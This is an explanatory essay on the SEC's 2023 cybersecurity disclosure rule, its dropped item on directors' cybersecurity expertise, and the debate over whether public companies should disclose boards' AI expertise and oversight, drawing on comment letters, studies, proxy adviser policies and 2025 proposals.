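# The SEC cybersecurity disclosure rule as a template for board oversight of AI

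## The cybersecurity rule, from the 2022 proposal to the 2023 final version

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring public companies to tell investors each year how their boards oversee the risk of cyberattacks, and to report any serious attack within days. The SEC's March 2022 proposal would also have required companies to name any director with expertise in cybersecurity, but the SEC dropped that requirement from the final version. Investors' advisers, researchers and lawyers have since argued over whether companies should make similar disclosures about artificial intelligence. In 2026 trade associations asked the SEC to repeal the cybersecurity rule.

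### What companies have to tell investors

A public company is one that must file regular reports with the SEC, usually because its shares trade on an exchange. SEC rules call it a "registrant" or an "issuer". The SEC makes the company publish information and, in principle, leaves investors to judge whether it is well run and its shares are worth buying. In practice, a company that has to describe something in public may change it first, and much of the fight over directors' expertise was about this effect.

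Three documents contain most of this information. The Form 10-K is the company's annual report to the SEC. A Form 8-K is a short report that the company files within days of certain important events. The proxy statement goes to shareholders before they vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Regulation S-K lists, in numbered items, the non-financial matters that filings must cover. For example, Item 401(e) covers directors' business experience, and Item 407(h) covers the board's role in overseeing risk.

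Many of these duties apply only to "material" information. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when making an investment decision, or if it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of what investors already knew. The test comes from Supreme Court cases, and the SEC (2023) refused requests for a cybersecurity version with fixed thresholds. It told companies to weigh harm to their reputation and customer relationships as well as financial losses. For example, the theft of a company's designs can be material immediately if the company can foresee the damage, even though the damage may not occur for months.

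Before 2023, no item of Regulation S-K specifically addressed cybersecurity. SEC staff in 2011 and the Commission in 2018 issued guidance explaining that the regulation's general items could already require companies to discuss cyber risk. SEC staff found that the resulting disclosures varied in how specific they were and often appeared among unrelated matters, where investors had trouble finding them.

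### The bill behind the idea

Congress had been considering a duty to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise since December 17, 2015, when Senators Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Disclosure Act. According to *New Bill Targets Cybersecurity Expertise on Boards of Directors*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the bill would have required public companies to describe any cybersecurity expertise on their boards. A company with none would have had to describe the other cybersecurity steps that its nominating committee took into account when choosing candidates. The bill would not have required any company to appoint an expert, but a company without one would in effect have had to explain why.

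Congress had still not passed the bill in February 2022, when seven senators asked the SEC to adopt the idea by rule. SC Media's *Senators want to require public companies to detail cyber expertise* reported that they wanted each company to tell investors whether its board had a cybersecurity expert and, if not, why not. The senators wrote that companies would remain free to deal with cyber threats as they chose.

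### Proposed Item 407(j)

A month later, on March 9, 2022, the SEC took up half of this by proposing a new Item 407(j) of Regulation S-K (SEC, 2022).

A company would begin by deciding whether any of its directors had "expertise in cybersecurity". The SEC left the term undefined, on the ground that such expertise can cover many different experiences, skills and tasks. It offered instead three kinds of evidence for companies to consider:

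- work experience in the field, for example as an information security officer, a security auditor or an incident response manager;
- a certification or degree in cybersecurity;
- other knowledge, skills or background, in areas running from security engineering to risk management and business continuity planning.

The list was open-ended, and its last entry was so broad that a company reading it generously might have claimed cybersecurity expertise for a director who had never worked in security.

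A company that decided it had a director with cybersecurity expertise would have had to name the director and describe the expertise fully. The disclosure would have appeared in the Form 10-K and, when shareholders were about to elect directors, in the proxy statement. A company that decided it had no such director could have said nothing. The senators wanted an explanation in that case. The SEC did not propose requiring one, but it asked the public whether companies should have to state that they had no expert. Investors could still have inferred from a company's silence that it had decided it had no expert, since it would otherwise have had to name one. But with no definition of expertise, they could not have distinguished a board without any relevant background from one whose lawyers read the word strictly.

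The last part was a safe harbor, a protection from legal liability. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents a company uses to sell securities, and it holds experts liable for the parts they vouch for. A director named under Item 407(j) would not count as an expert for that purpose or any other. Being named would not add to that director's duties or reduce those of the other directors.

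### The comments

The SEC received more than 150 letters about the whole proposal. In its notes on Item 407(j), it listed 11 letters from supporters and 35 that made the main opposing argument, that cyber risk is not intrinsically different from the other risks directors handle. Trade associations, law firms and large companies wrote many of the 35, so the count is a poor guide to what shareholders wanted. Supporting investors included CalPERS, the California public pension fund, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which said shareholders needed the information to cast informed votes on directors. Other supporters called a board's expertise a useful starting point for judging a company's approach to cybersecurity.

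One opponent argued in a comment letter that directors face a changing range of risks and need broad skills in overseeing management more than deep knowledge of any single risk. A board that added a specialist for every new risk would fill up with specialists. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), which supported the item, shared some of this worry. In its comment letter, the NACD (2022) asked the SEC not to require any particular kind of expertise, because that might eventually lead to specialized board seats and weaker boards.

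Commenters raised several other objections on the assumption that companies would respond to the item by recruiting experts. Some said there were too few candidates and that smaller companies would find it hardest to get one. The US Chamber of Commerce worried that favoring formal credentials could hold back people from underrepresented groups, because degrees and certifications cost money. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that companies might pay for a director with money they would otherwise spend on defenses.

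The weight these objections deserve depends on how much pressure companies would have felt to recruit experts, and the two sides hardly differed on that. The NACD observed that disclosure standards in Regulation S-K often become operating standards for boards. Digital Directors Network (2025), a group that trains and certifies executives for board service, later petitioned the SEC to bring the item back. It agreed that most companies would have added an expert and called this the needed outcome. It dismissed the shortage of candidates as a fallacy but gave no count of the people available. The loose definition would have eased the shortage but made the label less informative. The worry about money looks weaker because one director's fee is small beside a large company's security budget, although it could matter at a very small company.

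Commenters also worried that naming directors as cybersecurity experts would discourage qualified people from joining boards, since foreign governments might put them under surveillance and hackers might try to embarrass them. Commenters on both sides largely endorsed the safe harbor as protection against lawsuits, but it did not address these risks.

The NACD sided firmly with the critics on one point, rejecting any duty to state that a board had no expert. It argued that such a statement could read as a sign of weakness and attract attackers, and that not every company is exposed enough to need an expert. It also distinguished expertise from oversight, anticipating the SEC's final choice. It argued that a board with a strong oversight process can hire outside experts to fill gaps in its knowledge, but that an expert director cannot make up for a poor process.

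### Peirce against, Lizárraga in favor

The commissioners voted three to one to propose the rule, with Hester Peirce dissenting. According to *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies* (Tonkovic, 2022), Peirce said the proposal flirted with making the SEC "the nation's cybersecurity command center", a role Congress had not given it. She argued that the SEC may regulate what public companies disclose but not what they do, and that it lacks the authority over them that it has over brokers and investment advisers. She also thought the SEC should cooperate with law enforcement agencies, which might want a company to delay disclosure while they pursued stolen funds. She called the incident reporting rules "sensible guideposts" but doubted that companies needed new rules on top of the 2018 guidance.

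Her distinction between disclosing and doing is hard to maintain for something like Item 407(j). Formally, the item required only a description, but its supporters valued it partly because it would change who sat on boards.

In *Remarks by Commissioner Lizárraga before the Digital Directors Network 2023 Conference*, delivered in May 2023, Commissioner Jaime Lizárraga (2023) defended the cybersecurity item by comparing it with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which companies disclose whether a financial expert sits on the audit committee. Lizárraga said that law had brought more financial experts onto boards and that the cybersecurity item could do the same for cybersecurity experts. Lizárraga also made the more conventional argument that consistent disclosures let investors compare companies. The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley is weakened by the fact that Congress ordered the financial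 expert rule by statute, while members of Congress had only asked for the cybersecurity rule in a letter and a bill that did not pass.

### Why the SEC dropped the item

The SEC dropped the item two months after that speech. Its Investor Advisory Committee, which the Dodd-Frank Act created to make non-binding recommendations, had supported most of the proposal but advised the Commission to reconsider this part. The SEC gave its reasons in a single paragraph of the final release. They concern what boards do and what investors need, and do not include the shortage of candidates, board diversity, the cost or the danger to named directors.

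The SEC began by saying that managers largely design and run effective cybersecurity processes. Hardly anyone disputed this, and the NACD had made the same point. But it settles little, because directors still need to be able to tell when managers are doing the job badly. Managers also prepare the accounts, and companies must still disclose whether the audit committee has a financial expert.

The SEC based its decision mostly on the view that directors with broad skills in risk management and strategy often oversee cybersecurity effectively without being experts, as they do other technical matters. It cited no study for this empirical claim. One of the comment letters had enclosed academic research pointing the other way, and its authors later published a field study, *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026), based on interviews with a small sample of 20 directors, 11 cybersecurity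 executives and 7 consultants. *Inexpert Supervision* concludes that directors without expertise may try hard and still provide mostly symbolic oversight, even when they carry out the same activities as expert directors. The inexpert directors did not see their own efforts as insufficient.

According to a passage from the study quoted by Digital Directors Network, this happens because some boards rely on the company's chief information security officer to teach them about cyber risk and even how to oversee it. These boards get their questions from the person they are supposed to question, and they are worse at noticing when that officer filters the information they receive.

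If that is right, a good process would not be enough, which weakens both the SEC's reason and the NACD's argument. But expert directors, security executives and consultants all have some interest in rating expertise highly, and interviews about the quality of oversight cannot show whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer or milder attacks. The petition's claim that expertise is "proven to reduce cybersecurity risk" goes well beyond the evidence. On balance, the SEC's claim that generalists "often" do the job well looks unsupported, but it has not been shown to be false.

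The SEC also agreed with critics that information about directors' expertise "may not be material information for all registrants". This is surely true, since a company with little exposure to cyber risk may not need an expert. But it is a weaker reason for dropping the item altogether, because the SEC had a milder remedy. It answered similar complaints elsewhere in the same rule by limiting a duty to material risks.

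The SEC also thought that investors could make sound investment decisions using the other disclosures it was adopting, which covered the company's processes and oversight by the board and management. The advisory committee's doubts about the expertise item give this some support, but the letters from CalPERS and the Council of Institutional Investors count against it. This reasoning also doesn't address the Council's request, which was for information to use in voting on directors. The SEC refused commenters' requests to put the oversight disclosure in the proxy statement, explaining that governance information there is meant to inform votes, while this disclosure helps investors assess risk. Shareholders deciding how to vote therefore got neither the expertise item nor the oversight description in the proxy statement.

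Finally, the SEC expected that a company which considered board expertise necessary to its risk management would probably disclose it anyway. That is plausible, since a company with a well-qualified director has good reason to say so. But when disclosure is voluntary, investors cannot tell whether a company that mentions no such director lacks one or has one and did not say so. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports a field study in which fewer than 15 percent of 1,000 randomly selected US public companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience. Nobody can say how many of the others had one.

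### What the SEC adopted

The commissioners adopted the final rule on July 26, 2023, by three votes to two, according to Cooley. Lizárraga voted for the rule, which no longer included the expertise item, and in *Improving the Quality of Cybersecurity Risk Management Disclosures* (2023) welcomed more consistent and timely information for investors. Peirce dissented again, and in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (2023) acknowledged that the final rule was better than the proposal but argued that it still ignored the limits of the SEC's authority.

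Item 106(c) of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe their oversight of cybersecurity risk in the Form 10-K. The SEC had proposed a longer version. Critics complained that so much detail would not help investors make decisions, and some asked for a high-level explanation instead. The SEC shortened the requirement, partly out of concern that a detailed list would push companies toward particular ways of organizing themselves.

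| Subject | Proposed Item 106(c), 2022 | Adopted Item 106(c), 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who on the board is responsible | Whole board, specific members or a committee | Description of the board's oversight, naming any responsible committee or subcommittee |
| How the board learns about cyber risks | Yes | Yes |
| How often the board discusses them | Yes | No |
| How the board fits them into strategy, risk management and financial oversight | Yes | No |
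| Management's role | All cybersecurity risks, plus carrying out policies | Material risks only |
| Which managers are responsible, and their expertise | Yes | Yes |
| Whether there is a chief information security officer, and to whom that person reports | Yes | No separate item |
| How those managers follow incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Whether managers report to the board | Yes, and how often | Yes, but not how often |

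The two deleted disclosure requirements that matter most for judging a board are how often it discusses cybersecurity and how cybersecurity fits into its strategy. A board that hears from its security chief every month and one that gets a single annual briefing can now file much the same description. The SEC noted that some companies might mention frequency when describing how the board stays informed, but it left that to them. Item 106(c) also doesn't require any particular standard of oversight. The SEC described the rule as indifferent to whether and how far a company chooses to manage its cyber risk.

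The final rule dropped the disclosure of expertise for directors but kept it for managers. Companies should disclose the relevant expertise of the managers responsible for cyber risk in enough detail "to fully describe the nature of the expertise", the wording the SEC had proposed for directors. An instruction lists the same three kinds of evidence as the proposal: work experience, degrees or certifications, and other knowledge or skills. The SEC evidently thought that companies could apply this test to managers and that investors could use the results.

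Alongside these annual descriptions, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and to describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company must make that judgment without unreasonable delay. It can postpone the report only in narrow cases, chiefly when the US Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

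The rule took effect on September 5, 2023. Item 106 applied to annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2023, so most companies first described their boards' oversight in early 2024. Incident reporting under Item 1.05 began on December 18, 2023, and smaller reporting companies had until June 15, 2024.

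## After 2023: should companies disclose which directors know AI?

Nobody appears to have introduced a bill in Congress or petitioned the SEC to make companies name the directors who know AI. The closest attempt is a July 2025 petition in which Digital Directors Network and nine other organizations asked the SEC to reinstate the dropped item on cybersecurity expertise. They asked only for disclosure of cybersecurity expertise, but AI was one of their reasons. They argued that it arms attackers and lets one company's weakness spread to many others, and that such changes have undone the SEC's case for relying on generalist directors. Two of the signatories, HiddenLayer and AI Guardian, sell products for securing or governing AI systems.

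Most commentators on AI in the boardroom don't mention the dropped item. They argue about whom a company should appoint, not what it should tell investors. Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, a memo from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, think very few companies depend on AI heavily enough to need an expert director. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Demands Attention From Corporate Boards to Avoid SEC Scrutiny* (2026), two lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs expect AI to follow cybersecurity as a subject of SEC scrutiny. They want directors to understand the basics and settle who is responsible for what, but see no need for experts in machine learning. Barnes & Thornburg's *Boards in the Age of AI* draws the same comparison with cybersecurity and also predicts that few boards will need technologists. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn’t Need An AI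 Specialist* recommends investing in general AI literacy instead of appointing a specialist.

Someone could agree with all of this and still favor disclosure, since a company can truthfully tell investors that it has no AI expert and doesn't need one. Gesser and colleagues themselves suggest using the proxy statement to explain what expertise the board draws on. Wenger (2026) works for Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which recommends to large investors how to vote. In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Wenger goes further and counts disclosing directors' AI skills among the steps a company can take to show good oversight, but does not call for a rule.

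### The audit committee's financial expert

The existing rule most like an AI expertise disclosure concerns accounting. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ordered the SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, has at least one financial expert. A company must name the expert and say whether he or she is independent of management, or explain why it has none.

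The SEC also defined the expert as someone who understands accounting principles and financial statements and can judge how those principles apply to estimates and reserves. The person must have prepared, audited, analyzed or evaluated statements about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervised people who did. He or she must also understand internal financial controls and what audit committees do. The SEC widened its proposed definition after companies complained that too few people would qualify, so a former chief executive who supervised a finance chief can count. Even so, the financial expert rule is stricter than proposed Item 407(j), which did not define an expert and let a company without one say nothing.

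In 1999, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules that made most listed companies put someone with accounting or financial management experience on the audit committee. Digital Directors Network therefore gives Sarbanes-Oxley too much credit when it says the law brought financial expertise onto every company's board for the first time. Because companies had to have such a person as well as disclose one, it is hard to say how much the disclosure did by itself. An AI disclosure rule would not be accompanied by a listing requirement.

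Research gives some support for putting financial experts on boards, but less for defining financial expertise broadly. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, measured stock returns over the three days around each of 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Share prices rose when the new director had an accounting background but did not react when the director had other financial expertise. The gains appeared only at companies that were already fairly well governed. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 similar companies that did not. Companies with an independent financial expert on the board or audit committee were less likely to have made a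 correction.

Both studies mostly cover appointments made before the disclosure rule took effect, so they are evidence that expertise matters but don't show that disclosing it does. Even the evidence on expertise is limited, because careful companies may be more likely to recruit accountants. For AI, the most useful result is probably the difference between accountants and other financial experts. If investors respond only to a specific kind of experience, they will learn little from a loose label.

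### Do technology experts change outcomes?

Researchers have found less about directors who know technology, and *Inexpert Supervision* relied on interviews alone. SiliconANGLE's *Boards of directors need to be more cyber-aware. That gets complicated* (2023) reported on an MIT Sloan survey of 600 board members. Fewer than half had regular contact with their company's security chief, and most of that contact was through presentations at board meetings. The article concluded that disclosing expertise might help or might backfire. A knowledgeable director could ease the problem the survey found, but a board could also ease it by meeting the security chief more often.

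In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Julia Higgs, Robert Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee reported more breaches between 2005 and 2014 than other companies. Newly formed committees accounted for the difference, and a breach became less likely as a committee became more established. These results could make the committees look worse than they are, because some boards may have set one up in response to an existing security problem, and a committee may also lead a company to detect and report more breaches.

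Peter Weill and colleagues (2019), in *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, searched directors' biographies for signs that they understood how new technologies would affect business. Of US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 24 percent had digitally savvy boards, and these companies had faster revenue growth and higher returns on assets. The difference appeared only when a board had at least three such directors. That is a problem for a rule modeled on Item 407(j), under which one named director would have satisfied most readers. The boards may not have caused the difference, however, because fast-growing technology companies tend to attract directors who know technology. None of these studies measured knowledge of AI.

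### The SEC's reasons, applied to AI

The SEC dropped the cybersecurity item partly because effective processes are "designed and administered largely at the management level". The same is true of AI processes at companies that use AI but don't develop it. At a bank that buys a tool for spotting fraud, managers choose the tool, test it and decide what data it can read. A Citigroup board committee reviews management's reports on its generative AI policies, according to Wenger's description of the company's 2025 proxy statement.

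Staff at a company that develops advanced models also do the training and testing. But releasing a new model can expose the whole company to lawsuits and regulators at once, so a board may want to keep that decision. OpenAI, then privately held, announced in September 2024 that a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, would oversee major releases and could delay one over safety concerns. Other developers may leave the decision to their chief executive. Where the board can stop a release, the SEC's description doesn't fit one of the company's most important decisions.

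A release decision is also a hard test of the SEC's view that directors with broad skills often do well without special knowledge. Suppose testers report that they tried and failed to get a new model to help design a dangerous virus. They may have failed because the model can't help, or because they had too little time or used poor methods. A generalist can ask who ran the tests and whether anyone disagreed, and may be the best person to weigh the cost of a delay. But someone has to judge the answers, and the executives who give them may be eager to launch. An expert director would know far less about the model than the staff do, yet could recognize a weak test. Broad skills go further at a company that uses AI, where directors mostly face more familiar questions, such as who pays when the tool makes a mistake and how quickly the company could stop using it.

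The SEC also said that information about expertise may not be material for every company. This is at least as true of AI, which is the entire business of some companies and a writing aid at others. As with cybersecurity, the SEC could limit a rule to companies where the risk matters, but it would have to choose the limit carefully. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 83 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. A rule for every company that reports AI as a risk would therefore cover most large companies, including many that don't need an expert director. The SEC could instead cover only the few companies that develop advanced models, and its reasoning is weakest for those companies.

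In 2023 the SEC could also say that the new disclosures about cybersecurity processes and oversight would give investors enough information. It has not adopted similar disclosure requirements for AI, so this reason does not apply to either kind of company. It would partly apply if the SEC followed its Investor Advisory Committee's 2025 recommendation on disclosing board oversight of AI.

Finally, the SEC expected companies that considered an expert necessary to say so voluntarily. Wenger's comparison of three companies' 2025 filings gives some reason to doubt that they will. Lockheed Martin identified directors with AI expertise. Citigroup identified none but described AI training for its directors. Meta, the only one of the three that develops advanced general-purpose models, disclosed neither directors' skills nor training, but it named the committee responsible for AI. Three companies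 are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the company most involved in AI does not always disclose the most. Meta also gives some shares extra votes, which Wenger notes masked strong support among outside shareholders for several AI proposals. Those shareholders would have had little power to replace a director even if Meta had disclosed more.

### Objections to expert directors, and the alternatives

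Gesser and colleagues raise most of the practical objections. They think few people have both deep AI knowledge and the other qualifications of a good director, and that many of those people have investments in AI companies or ties to vendors. A company that appoints an AI expert may also face questions about why it has no expert on, say, political or environmental risk. Digital Directors Network dismisses a similar worry about one-issue directors in cybersecurity as the "one-trick pony fallacy", arguing that security chiefs are also experienced business executives. That is probably true of many security chiefs, but it is less clear for AI experts, because a board might be choosing between an executive who has managed AI products and a researcher who has never run a business.

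Gesser and colleagues also worry that other directors will defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. Digital Directors Network instead expects them to learn informally from the expert. Neither offers data on how often these outcomes occur. But boards without an expert may rely on the executive they oversee, as some did in *Inexpert Supervision*. Deferring to a fellow director is the smaller problem if that director is independent of management, which is why the conflicts of interest matter so much.

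AI expertise also becomes outdated quickly. A director who managed a machine learning team ten years ago may know little about what current systems can do. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, a report from the accounting firm EY, warn that oversight takes more than credentials when technology changes this fast. They suggest that companies also describe directors' continuing education and the independent advice the board receives. Companies could partly address the problem of outdated expertise by disclosing when and where a director gained AI experience, not just that the director has it.

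Training is the most popular alternative to an expert. In 2022 the NACD, whose business includes educating directors, asked the SEC to count courses on cyber risk as a form of expertise. Training reaches the whole board and avoids a search for rare candidates, but a director who has taken a short course could end up with the same label as one who has spent a career in the field. In its petition, Digital Directors Network cites NIS2, a European Union cybersecurity directive that expects board members to take training and holds them responsible for approving security measures. It argues that meeting those duties requires expert directors. But the directive calls for training, so it better supports the NACD's position.

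Boards can also hire advisers. Gesser and colleagues point to section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which protects directors from liability when they rely in good faith on officers or carefully chosen outside experts. This protection does not make directors good at oversight. Digital Directors Network objects that a board cannot outsource its responsibilities, and it is right that someone on the board must know when to call an adviser and what to ask. Still, a developer's board that wants a second opinion on a safety test may learn more from a hired specialist than from a director with expertise in a different area of AI.

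Several opponents of the cybersecurity item told the SEC that companies could instead disclose which outside experts the board uses, what training directors have had, and how often the board meets with the security chief. An AI version could include the same disclosures. They would be harder to inflate than a claim of expertise, and they would be useful at companies that have no reason to recruit an expert.

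### How many companies name directors with AI expertise

Large companies increasingly advertise their directors' AI experience, even though no rule requires them to. Henderson and Smith counted how many cited such experience in their proxy statements. In the Axios article *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, Hawkins (2026) cited a much lower figure from another report, and The Conference Board found very little AI expertise in companies' disclosures.

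| Source | Sample and date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 proxy season | Companies citing AI experience for at least one director | 37% (11% in 2022) |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 proxy season | Directors whose AI experience the proxy statement cites | 5% (1% in 2022) |
| Hawkins | S&P 500, reported April 2026 | Companies with at least one director with AI-related expertise | 13% |
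| The Conference Board | S&P 500, December 2025 | AI expertise disclosed among directors | Under 3% |

The Conference Board's figure is close to EY's 5 percent if it is a share of directors, but far below the other counts if it is a share of companies. A few months' difference in timing doesn't easily explain the gap between 37 and 13 percent. More likely, "experience" covers more people than "expertise". For example, a company can cite AI experience for a director who chaired a firm while it introduced chatbots.

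Digital Directors Network cites a 2024 report that found directors with applied cybersecurity experience at only 12 percent of S&P 500 companies. It would be odd if three times as many large companies had directors who were real experts in AI, since fewer people in that field are old and senior enough to serve on boards. WilmerHale's *AI In the Public Interest* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66 percent of boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. So the 37 percent is best read as the share of companies that want investors to know about a director's AI experience, however slight.

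Many more companies volunteer the information now than in 2022, which supports the SEC's prediction that they would. But investors cannot tell a director who has researched AI from a chairman whose experience is with chatbots. A duty to describe the expertise, like the one in Item 407(j), would help. For cybersecurity, the NACD also suggested requiring each company to publish its own definition of expertise, so that investors could at least see when a company's standard was low.

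### What proxy advisers expect

Proxy advisers have gone further than the SEC, but they don't ask every company for an AI expert. Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US voting policy for 2025. The section, as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*, asks companies that develop or use AI to disclose the board's role and how they make sure directors are "fully versed" in the subject, which companies can do through training.

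Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026) shows that Glass Lewis considers directors' oversight of AI in its voting recommendations only after an AI-related incident. Glass Lewis is much stricter about financial expertise. Under its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, it may recommend a vote against the chair of an audit committee that has no financial expert, or whose expert lacks a sufficient financial background.

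Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other large proxy adviser, belongs to a group that also rates companies' governance for investors. *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore* (Ervine, 2025) reported that the group added AI to those ratings in October 2025. The new questions ask whether the board oversees AI, how many directors have AI skills and whether the company has policies on developing and using AI. Companies could check and correct their data before the new scores came out. The skills question gives companies a reason to list more directors as having AI skills, and that number is easy to inflate.

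Investors may soon get less uniform advice. Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) reports that Glass Lewis will replace its single voting policy with four sets of recommendations starting in 2027. The same disclosure about a company's directors could then satisfy one set and fall short of another.

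## 2025: proposals to make companies disclose how their boards oversee AI

In late 2025 two groups asked the SEC to do more about AI disclosure. A team of researchers proposed an AI version of the cybersecurity rule, with incident reports and a section in the annual report. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for guidance covering, among other things, how boards oversee AI. Neither group proposed making companies name directors with AI expertise.

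### An incident report for AI

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding an item to Form 8-K for AI incidents. They modeled it on Item 1.05, which gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack they have judged material. They define an AI incident as a development arising from the use of AI that has a meaningful effect on the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, and a sudden loss of access to another company's model that a product depends on.

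Companies would have to report incidents based on their effects, not the technology involved. A company could replace its model without reporting anything, but would have to report if the new model failed badly enough to matter to investors. One failure could also lead to several reports. If a developer's model went down for a week, both the developer and any public company whose product stopped working might have to report it.

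Strauss and colleagues do not list what an incident report would contain. Item 1.05 requires companies to describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, and those headings would suit an outage better than the mispriced loans. A cyberattack involves an intruder, which usually sets it apart from normal business, but a loan model makes some mistakes every day. The company would have to decide when the mistakes had become an incident, and it might not notice them for months. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies watch for warning signs, such as unusual changes in how many loans a model refuses or how often users get past its safeguards. A warning sign would prompt lawyers to consider whether the company had something material to report.

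The proposed section of the Form 10-K would be broader, with board oversight only a small part of it. Companies would explain where they use AI and why, how they test and monitor it, and which outside models, data sources and cloud providers they depend on. They would also identify who is accountable for AI in management and on the board. Standard machine-readable labels would help analysts compare companies.

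President Trump had recently proposed that public companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Strauss and colleagues, who care more about the quality of disclosures than their frequency, argue that fixed reporting dates encourage companies to arrange decisions around the calendar and may delay important news. If quarterly reports end, they want stronger reporting of events as they happen. They disclose that O'Reilly has invested in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which had proposed ending quarterly reports. Their argument is persuasive for incidents but matters less for board oversight, which seldom changes suddenly, so an annual description is probably often enough.

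Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 to show that companies now disclose too little. A language model classified about two-thirds of the filings as positive in tone. Most of the filings covered commercial news, such as licensing deals, and few covered safety. The researchers conclude that companies use the form to promote their AI business and rarely to report its risks. But few AI failures may have been large enough to report, and Strauss and colleagues identify no material failure that a company left out of its filings.

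### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

The Investor Advisory Committee had been considering AI disclosure since the Biden administration. On March 6, 2025, it held a panel on the subject with speakers from asset managers, AI companies, governance organizations and law schools (Sherman and Lewin, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*, 2025). A draft recommendation followed in November. The draft drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025).

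According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee cited figures showing that some 60 percent of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk, but only 40 percent made AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclosed anything about board oversight of AI. The 40 percent figure already looks out of date, since The Conference Board found 83 percent disclosing AI as a risk in 2025. But the committee's main complaint was that the disclosures were "uneven and inconsistent", which can still be true when more companies make them. It blamed the lack of an agreed definition of AI, the lack of full SEC guidance and the difficulty of measuring AI's effects. It also thought uncertainty about what is material led some companies to overstate their use of AI and others to underreport it.

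On December 4, 2025, the committee recommended that the SEC issue guidance requiring companies to:

- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
- disclose the board's mechanisms, "if any", for overseeing how the company deploys AI;
- report how they deploy AI and, if material, its effects on internal operations and, separately, on consumers.

AI's effects on internal operations could include layoffs and retraining. On the consumer side, an airline might explain how AI influences its prices. Companies would have up to a year to prepare.

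The oversight part concerns whether the board or one of its committees is responsible for overseeing AI, because investors want to know whether there are "clear lines of authority". None of the disclosures would tell investors which directors know about AI, which fits the committee's earlier doubts about the item on directors' cybersecurity expertise.

The words "if any" would let a company answer that its board does not oversee AI. Item 106(c), which requires companies to describe their boards' oversight of cybersecurity risk, does not include those words. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) argues that investors would want to know if a board was doing nothing. Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that even this wording "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function". In its account of the meeting, the law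 firm Mayer Brown suggested that probably no company would admit to needing no oversight, and it expected companies to use generic language instead.

Both predictions are plausible, so the words "if any" may excuse few companies in practice. A restaurant chain could respond by adding AI to its audit committee's agenda, which would take little of its directors' time. Creating a new committee just to avoid an embarrassing answer would waste more of it.

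The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favor, two against and two abstentions, without naming who voted which way. The D&O Diary, citing a Law360 article, quotes one opponent's fear that the recommendations were headed in "the exact opposite direction as the Commission". Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, reports that another member, John Gulliver, worried about adding disclosure requirements while the SEC was trying to streamline them. Both concerns were largely about the SEC's current policy and leave open whether investors need the information.

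### How closely it follows the cybersecurity rule

Mayer Brown found the recommendation "consistent in spirit, in many respects" with the cybersecurity rule. Both respond to uneven disclosure and call for companies to describe what their boards do. But the committee recommended no incident report and no separate AI section in Regulation S-K. According to the draft that Ervine quotes, the committee considered four existing items "flexible enough" to cover AI: Item 101 (the company's business), Item 103 (lawsuits), Item 106 (cybersecurity) and Item 303 (management's discussion of financial results).

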